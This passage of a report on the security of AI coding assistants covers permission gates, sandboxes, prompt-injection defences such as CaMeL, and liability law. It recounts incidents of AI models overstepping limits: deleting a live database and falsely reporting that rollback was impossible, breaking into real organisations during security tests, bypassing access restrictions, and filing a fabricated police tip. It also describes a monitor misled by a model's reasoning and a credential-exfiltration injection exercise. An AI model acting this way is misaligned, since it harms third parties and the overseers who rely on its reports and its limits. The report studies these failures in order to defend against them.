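The testers had less to lose than a developer at work because the project was not theirs. That may explain part of their low score, but it hardly explains the decline over a session. Commands that are dangerous in any project are also easier to recognise than commands that are dangerous only in this one. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent study, gave Claude Code tasks that made the user's aim clear but not how far the assistant was allowed to go. Auto mode missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic reported at the time, particularly because the classifier did not check edits to files.

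Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

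The sandbox avoids most of these problems by requiring fewer decisions, but it takes work to set up. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new thing the assistant needs to do requires another rule. A developer who tires of writing rules may switch the sandbox off.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A sandbox limits the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. Some designs also prevent the model that decides what to do from reading text an attacker might have written.

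The most developed is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Christoph Kern, whose account of Safe Coding rests on a similar idea, is one of the researchers. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model reads web pages and other untrusted text, but it cannot use any tools. If the shop's developer asks for the current version of a payment library, the plan might look like this:

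```python
page = fetch("https://docs.pay.example/install")
version = read(page, "Which version is current?")
install("paylib", version)
```

An instruction hidden in the page can make `read` return the wrong version, perhaps an old one with a known flaw. But it cannot add a line to the plan that sends passwords anywhere, because the plan was complete before anything opened the page. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call. A rule could, for example, prevent text from a web page from determining where data goes, much as text from a customer can never become a `TrustedSqlString`.

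CaMeL's protection makes some tasks fail. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as answering email and paying bills, it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The drop would probably be larger in programming, because an assistant repairing a failed test has to read the error message before it can choose its next step, and a library's documentation may contain legitimate instructions to run a setup command.

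A looser version of the idea has a sub-agent, a second copy of the assistant, read the page and report back only structured facts. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main assistant trusts the report more than it would trust the page.

Codex in the cloud runs in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the packages the project needs, using any passwords required. Codex then removes the passwords, and the assistant starts work offline. Misleading text can still lead the assistant to damage the code, but there is little left to steal and no way to send it out. However, if the assistant finds partway through that it needs another package, it can't download it unless the team has allowed it. By default, Codex's web search uses stored copies of pages, which reduces the risk from pages an attacker has just altered.

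### Training models to resist injection

Training models to resist attacks requires none of these restrictions, and models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt their text over 100 attempts, they succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time.

Even if assistants obey a planted instruction only 0.1% of the time, the risk matters when many of them read the same text. If an attacker planted an instruction in popular documentation and assistants opened it 100,000 times, they would obey the instruction about 100 times.

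In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested newer models for Anthropic on 72 scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

| Assistant | Safeguard outside the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code, latest models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
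| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

With Claude, almost all the protection came from the model. The drop from 0.09% to zero was only a couple of attacks, too few to show that auto mode helped. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but Codex with the reviewer still did worse than Claude Code with no safeguard.

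The finding of zero successful attacks is also less certain than it looks. Repeating the same 72 scenarios adds little variety, and if only the scenarios count as independent trials, the true success rate could be up to about 4%. The attackers had prepared their texts against Opus 4.7 and could not adapt them to the models in the test. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, and Anthropic paid for the study.

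Training offers weak protection when a harmful instruction seems to come from the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic says that a human contractor would have done the same, and that only limits on file and network access would have helped. The comparison is too generous to the model, since a careful contractor might well ask why anybody needs the credentials. But a model trained to follow its user has little basis for treating the instruction as suspect.

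### Replit's missing boundary

An assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. When Replit's assistant wiped Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, only his instruction to change nothing protected the data. The assistant then wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reported that the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a planning mode that prevents the assistant from changing anything. All of these changes are to the tools around the model. With separate databases, an assistant that ignores a freeze would destroy test data instead of live data. In the planning mode, a freeze would hold even if the assistant tried to ignore it.

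### Security tests that reached the internet

Replit had no boundary between the assistant and the live data. In several of Anthropic's security tests, people believed there was a boundary, but it did not work.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the review had missed. A much wider search afterwards found no others as serious.

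In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model also attacked outside systems, but stopped when it realised they were real.

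Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

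The report describes this as recklessness in pursuing the task combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also says that Claude should behave properly when other safeguards fail. Isolation is easier to act on, since a team can test whether a sandbox has a connection before starting a model. It is harder to verify how a model will behave. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about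 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show how they would act in a real one.

Anthropic tried the monitors on the three main incidents, with mixed results. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

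The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, as was its usual practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because no barrier kept the model off the internet, its judgement was the main safeguard, and that judgement failed in those nine runs.

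These models were told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant would do the same while adding a login page. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Milder failures also occurred in tasks unrelated to attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the incidents in the security tests.

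In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police department flagged the tip, dated 18 July, as spam and did not pass it on to investigators, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and the department processed none of them, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

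Haiku's instructions forbade it to log in, open an account, buy anything, give personal details or send anything destructive. They did not mention forms in general, according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions usually has such gaps. Good judgement should help to fill them, because nobody needs a rule to know that inventing evidence in a murder case is wrong.

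A proxy that let the model open pages but not send anything would probably have stopped the tip and the visa applications, even if nobody had foreseen them. It would also have blocked the harmless forms that were part of the test. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

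## Whether several layers do better than a safer model alone

In Anthropic's security tests, the network isolation failed and then the models' judgement did too. Supporters of layered defence expect any safeguard to fail sooner or later, so they want others behind it.

### The case for layers

The idea is much older than coding assistants. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that security courses still teach. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise them, and four apply directly to assistants:

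- Fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it, as a database table with row-level security does.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access, as a sandbox's proxy checks every network request.
- Least privilege: a program gets only the powers it needs. The token in the PocketOS accident, which opened the company's whole hosting account, broke this principle.
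- Separation of privilege: a dangerous step requires two parties to agree. The example in the slides is launching a missile.

Separation of privilege comes closest to layered defence. For example, an assistant needs a person's consent to run the most destructive commands in Prisma's library, so the assistant's mistake alone is not enough to wipe a database.

Supporters also point out that each safeguard has gaps that another can fill. A sandbox doesn't detect SQL injection, a type checker doesn't stop an assistant from deleting files, and a model may notice a danger that no rule covers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the same reasoning when it advises developers to limit the damage from prompt injection. Android's memory allocator would have contained the one known memory flaw in the system's Rust code.

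Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible, which counts against adding layers without limit. Each extra safeguard is more software to configure and can have flaws of its own, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the added work and risk.

### How much a second layer adds

The chance that two safeguards both fail is:

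```text
P(both fail) = P(first fails) * P(second fails, given that the first has failed)
```

In the Java tests by Lu and colleagues, about 37% of GPT-5.5's valid programs misused a security library. Suppose the assistant correctly fixes every flaw that a checker reports in these programs. If the checker misses 40% of the flaws, about 15% of the programs stay flawed (0.37 × 0.40), and if it misses 80%, about 30% stay flawed.

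A checker might find 60% of the flaws in a general collection but only 20% of those GPT-5.5 leaves, because both learned from the same public code and treat a constant salt as normal. A team therefore needs to know how often the checker misses the flaws that the team's own model makes.

This calculation can also be used to compare extra layers with better models. In the Endor Labs test, the insecure share of working code fell from about 70% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% with GPT-6 Astra. Keeping the old model and adding a checker that misses 83% of flaws would have had the same effect. A decent checker can thus reduce flaws more than a new model version, and a team can use both. The gains don't simply multiply, though, because a better model probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, and a checker finds those most easily.

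Multiplying safeguards' failure rates is riskiest when the rates are small. If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. But if just 1% of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail together about one time in 91,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

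### Which layers fail together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. People hoped to run several such programs side by side so that they could outvote a faulty one. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain.

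Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI assistants. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle is enough if the points form a long, flat triangle. Assistants from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

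Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others failed about 416 times each, almost the same as the average for the faulty programs other than the very bad one. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made, but not those that two members shared.

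In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the expected gain when they came from at least two models, and 24% when one model wrote all five. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

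Both studies are about wrong answers rather than security, and about programs rather than reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. In one review, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of them. The table shows what a second review added.

| Second reviewer | Missed, of the 94 | Missed by both, of all 150 |
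|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 again | 86 (91%) | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 (69%) | 43% |

A second opinion from another company's model was clearly more useful. But GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those Claude had missed, so the two models tended to miss the same errors.

It is less clear that the difference between the models helped. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Claude's second review was weaker than its first. But on the programs alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The study is small and used an automatic matching program to determine which errors counted as found.

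Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, accepts that a model family may overlook the flaws it tends to produce. The paper proposes several reviewers, possibly using different models, that must agree before a change is merged.

It is unclear whether this will work as well with future models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors* relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which may explain the disagreement.

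A type checker doesn't share these habits with a model. It rejects plain text as an SQL command however often the model saw that pattern in training. But its miss rate is not necessarily low, because it catches practically all the flaws its rules cover and none of the others. If safe types covered the flaws in half of GPT-5.5's faulty programs, the share of faulty programs would fall from 37% to about 18%, and running the type checker again would not lower it further. The advantage over an AI reviewer, whose gaps are much harder to identify, is that the team knows in advance which flaws remain and can choose the next layer to catch them.

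### Adding static analysis to the same tasks

Few experiments add or remove layers while keeping the tasks the same. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) did this with static analysis in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool, checks the program after the model writes each line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue.

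They compared this with two ways of revising a finished program: the model reviews its own code without any tool, or it repairs the code using a report from Bandit, a Python analyser. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The last column compares how much text the model generated.

| Layers | Working | Working and secure | Text generated |
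|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Model and its own review | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| Model and Bandit, after writing | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Model and Semgrep, while writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7× |

Each extra layer produced more secure programs but also broke some that had worked. Much of the gain came from checking the code a second time, since the model's own review did nearly as well as the analysers. The main advantage of using Semgrep while the code was being written was its low cost. The security scores are approximate because another AI model assigned them. That model agreed with each of two human experts on about three-quarters of a sample, and the experts agreed with each other on only two-thirds.

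These tasks suited an analyser. On another set, SecEvalPlus, 62% of DeepSeek's working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% of those insecure programs. If the model had fixed every flagged program, 59% of the working programs would still have been insecure. So even a checker that shares nothing with the model can add almost no protection.

On BaxBench's web applications, the extra layer did harm. Semgrep's most common alert flagged a network setting that the task required. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the application unreachable. DeepSeek's share of working and secure applications fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly on any of the three sets. A team that sends alerts to its assistant should first switch off the rules that conflict with its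 own design.

### Adding tests and instructions

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, gave models security tests in two ways. They showed the model the tests before it wrote the program, or they ran the tests afterwards and returned any failures for up to two rounds of repair. Hidden tests with different attacks then decided whether the program worked and was secure. These are the results on 11 tasks from the benchmark CodeGuard+, with five attempts each:

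| What the model received | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 76.4% | 89.1% |
| Failed tests to repair | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| The tests in advance | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| Both | 89.1% | 81.8% |

Qwen did better with both uses of the tests than with either alone. Showing DeepSeek the tests in advance made its results worse. Every program passed the tests the model had seen, so the repair stage had nothing to fix, although 18% failed the hidden tests. Because the same tests served as both the instructions and the check, the check missed everything the instructions left out. DeepSeek did best when it saw only the tests it had failed.

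The differences in this table come from a handful of programs, and none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant. Its larger counts are more informative. Of 465 programs, many of which already passed, repair based on failed tests made 80 to 83 both working and secure. It spoiled zero to three that had been both, depending on how the system presented the failures. This took about 0.8 extra calls to the model per program, a small addition compared with the 18-fold cost of DeepSeek's self-review.

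Security instructions had less predictable effects. On another benchmark, a general security reminder raised one Qwen model's score from 28.9% to 44.4% but cut another's from 22.2% to 11.1%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), explicit security instructions lowered five older models' average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Specific reference material can help much more. Lu and colleagues measured how many of GPT-5.5's programs were valid and free of known misuse. Giving the model passages retrieved from their whole collection raised that share from 59.8% to as much as 91.4%. Giving it the same list of mistakes that the researchers checked for raised the share to 94.1%.

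Neither Lunghi and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues included a safe framework, so their experiments do not measure how much analysers and tests add once a framework has removed the common flaws. The best indirect evidence is the token task of Santos de Moura and colleagues, where 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. If Python's stricter library explains the whole difference, it was as effective as a checker that misses about one flaw in twenty, and it needed no extra calls to the model. However, it prevents only one kind of flaw.

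### Whether safeguards make people careless

Developers may take less care if they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. The best-known evidence for this kind of overconfidence is a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, who gave 47 students and professionals security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. The assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model very different from the current product of the same name. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that certain ways of prompting improved the results and recommends giving the assistant more context and rephrasing requests.

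Other experiments gave different results. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs in a C programming task than students without it. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security only on the more complex problems.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professionals. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open a TLS connection, and the other to access a user's Gmail account through Google's authorisation service. Copilot raised the number of working Gmail solutions from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22 and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

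No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. None of the TLS programs checked the host name, the same omission that Georgiev and colleagues had found in Java software in 2012. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry's result but was not statistically significant. Because every solution was insecure, the study could hardly have detected a moderate effect of Copilot on security.

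The study did show that most developers left an available safeguard unused. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all knew that the researchers would assess security. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code from the saved sessions, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified TLS version and 42% of the missing host name checks. Its review missed three of the flaws in the Gmail programs.

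Developers may also be thinking about security later in their work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 engineers and observation of their work, found that the engineers thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. Their reviews may not catch what they miss earlier. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design*, cite interviews in which developers were more confident of catching flaws in AI-written code than their performance justified.

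The objection to layered defence assumes that developers read code less carefully after their team adds a linter or a sandbox, but these studies test only the effect of having an assistant. The drop in care would also have to be large to cancel the benefit of the added layer. Suppose the model leaves flaws in 37% of programs and a human reviewer misses 40% of them, so that about 15% of programs stay flawed. If the team adds a linter that catches 40% of the flaws before the review, the reviewer would have to miss more than two-thirds of the rest for the team to be worse off.

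Carelessness matters most for safeguards that depend on attention, such as warnings and approval requests. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they answered more requests. A compiler error or a closed network connection works even when the developer is tired, as long as nobody has switched it off. A team that relies on human review can measure how often reviewers miss flaws by occasionally planting a known one in a pull request and removing it before the change goes into use. Anthropic planted dangerous commands for the same purpose.

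## Who should answer when a safeguard fails

When several safeguards all miss the same flaw, several people could have prevented the harm. Each can blame the others, so a court, a contract or a law has to settle who pays.

### A leak with several possible causes

Suppose the online shop's payment service runs a test server with a home-made certificate. The assistant can't connect to it, so it switches the certificate check off:

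```python
check = False
requests.post(PAYMENT_URL, json=order, verify=check)
```

The shop's linter has a rule against `verify=False`, but the rule matches only that exact text, so the linter reports nothing. A developer skims the pull request, sees that the tests pass and approves it. The shop then starts using the code with the live payment service. Months later, an attacker on the network poses as that service and collects card numbers, and the shop's customers lose $200,000.

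The assistant's maker, the people who wrote the linter, the developer and the payment service could each have prevented this. The volunteers who maintain the `requests` library also played a part, since they offer the setting that turns off the check.

### Cost, control, profit and approval

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. An American judge, Learned Hand, had given a rule for how much care to expect in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Someone should take a precaution if:

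```text
B < P * L
```

Here `B` is the cost of the precaution, `L` is the loss, and `P` is either the probability of the accident or the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability.

Say the shop has a 1% chance of such a leak each year. If more careful review halved that chance, it would save an expected $1,000 a year (0.005 × $200,000). Ten extra minutes on each of 500 pull requests, at $60 an hour, would cost $5,000, so the review isn't worthwhile for this flaw alone. If the linter's developers spend $2,000 on a rule that follows the value of `check`, and 1,000 shops use it, the cost is $2 per shop. The assistant's maker can spread the cost of better training over even more customers. The payment service might do best of all by putting a free, ordinary certificate on its test server, since nobody would then have had a reason to turn the check off.

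Another approach is to hold whoever controls the default responsible. This clears the maintainers of `requests`, whose default was safe. But the assistant's maker also sets a default for what the assistant does when a connection fails and it has no instructions for that case. The maker could have it stop and ask. The principle works best when one party clearly chose an unsafe default, as Railway did by having its API delete data immediately, and less well when somebody switched off a safe one.

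One could also make those who profit from an activity pay for the harm it causes. They can usually afford the damages or insurance, and volunteers wouldn't have to pay. The shop and the assistant's maker both profit here, but the principle doesn't determine how much each should pay, since the shop earns far more from its payment page than the maker earns from the shop's subscription.

Finally, responsibility could rest with the developer who accepted the code, or in practice with the shop, since employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes at work. The developer was in the best position to know that the code would handle real card numbers, and a shop that never had to answer for its software would have little reason to pay for reviews and linters. However, approval is often a weak check. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and many people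 who build applications with assistants can't judge the code at all.

| | Could prevent the leak cheaply | Controls a relevant default | Profits | Approved the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linter's authors | Yes | Yes, the rules it applies | Only if they sell it | No |
| Maintainers of `requests` | No, the default was already safe | Yes, and it was safe | No | No |
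| Payment service | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shop and its developer | Only by costly review | Yes, the build settings | Yes | Yes |

The principles conflict partly because they serve different purposes. The customers need someone identifiable who can pay, and that is the shop. Preventing the next leak depends more on the companies and volunteers whose products many shops use.

The law can serve both purposes through joint and several liability, under which victims can claim the whole loss from any responsible party, and that party can recover shares from the others. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, proposes this in a model bill for US states. Each party's share would depend on its contribution to the harm. If a court assigned 40% of the responsibility for the leak to the assistant's maker, the shop would pay its customers $200,000 and recover $80,000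 from the maker.

### What terms of service place on the user

Contracts between companies and their customers often prevent such a recovery. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals required users to evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate. They capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. A developer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, where the law allows such a cap. These terms apply the approval principle and leave almost all the remaining cost with the user.

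AI companies have some good reasons for such terms. They can't see where a customer will run the code or whether anyone has tested it, and a $20 subscription can't cover the cost of insuring every program written with it. But they have accepted other risks. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Security flaws are harder to insure because the risk depends much more on the customer's own care.

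The Future of Life Institute objects that these contracts pass liability to businesses that can do little to test or safeguard the models. Its product liability bill would void terms in business-to-business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. The frontier developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had changed the model substantially and unforeseeably. An ordinary request from the shop's developer would hardly count as that kind of change.

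Making AI companies liable for harm from insecure code would give them a stronger reason to prevent it. They would probably also charge more, so careful customers might pay for careless ones. Courts could limit that problem if they were allowed to reduce a company's share of the damages when the customer ignored an obvious warning.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices that companies supply commercially. It came into force on 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, and applies from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. One duty starts earlier under the act's timetable. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their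 product.

Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the act's first annex, which contains the requirement closest to this report's subject. A manufacturer must supply its product "with a secure by default configuration" where its risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, unless it agrees otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. A product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must normally deal with new ones for at least five years.

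The act excludes websites that don't support the functions of a product, however insecure their code is. But if the shop also offers a phone app that needs the same server to take payments, the server probably counts as part of the app. The shop would then have to meet the act's requirements for the payment code too, presumably even if an assistant wrote it.

A company that sells an assistant as installable software is also a manufacturer. Regulators might ask whether Claude Code's sandbox, which is off until the user turns it on, counts as a secure default configuration. The requirement covers the assistant's own security but does not clearly cover the security of the code it writes.

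The act may not cover the company behind the model. It covers a cloud service only if the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed, and the product cannot perform one of its functions without the service. A model that Anthropic runs for its own assistant, Claude Code, could meet that test, but the same model is less likely to meet it when used by another company's assistant, such as Cursor.

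### Compensation in Europe

Public authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, so it does not itself compensate the shop's customers. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) provides for compensation. According to the Act, the Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they are responsible for damage caused by an unsafe product even if they were not at fault. They can also be liable for failing to provide security updates.

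The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies can't use a contract to escape their liability to the injured person. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in it, but the volunteers who wrote the software cannot.

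Even so, it would do little for the shop's customers. The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself, so stolen card numbers would probably not be enough. The loss of a customer's family photos, if an assistant deleted them, would be much more likely to qualify.

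The customers' clearest claim would be under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and would normally be against the shop. The regulation requires a business that decides how to use personal data to keep that data secure, and gives people a right to compensation for damage from a breach of its rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability legislation after recent incidents with AI agents, and discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system.

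### American rules and proposals

The US government took a voluntary approach with Secure by Design, which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched in 2023. Under the programme, CISA asks software makers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. Companies that signed its 2024 pledge promised to work towards goals such as reducing whole classes of vulnerability. A model maker or tool maker could sign, but the pledge was not legally binding and gave the victims of a leak no right to compensation. Two of the programme's leading officials, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025.

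California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to disclose their safety practices and report critical incidents. According to its sponsor's announcement, published by the California State Senate, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The shop's American customers would therefore rely mostly on older law, such as negligence.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a set of requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties for violations, and says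 that states could adopt stronger protections.

This liability rule suits cases where a model takes a harmful action better than cases where it writes insecure code. When Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, they acted directly against third parties. The shop's customers are also third parties, but the attacker acted against them, and the model only wrote a faulty line. PocketOS, whose assistant deleted its database, was the assistant's user and not a third party, so it might have no claim under the rule. Courts would also have to decide whether an action the developer requested or approved can count as unintended. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of three current bills on frontier AI, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

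Two other proposals focus on AI agents. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

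The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, fits the leak better. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. To show that a design is defective, a claimant would normally have to prove three things, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki:

1. The risk of harm was foreseeable.
2. A reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided it.
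3. Without that alternative, the product was not reasonably safe.

A claimant against the assistant's maker could point to a rival assistant that sets up a list of trusted authorities instead of disabling the check. Tests that give several assistants the same task, as Wu and colleagues did with YAML files, would be useful evidence. Secure defaults would gain legal weight because once one company has shown that a safer design works, its competitors would find it harder to call their own designs reasonable. The maker could reply that a model's answers vary from run to run, so one bad answer does not prove that the design is defective.

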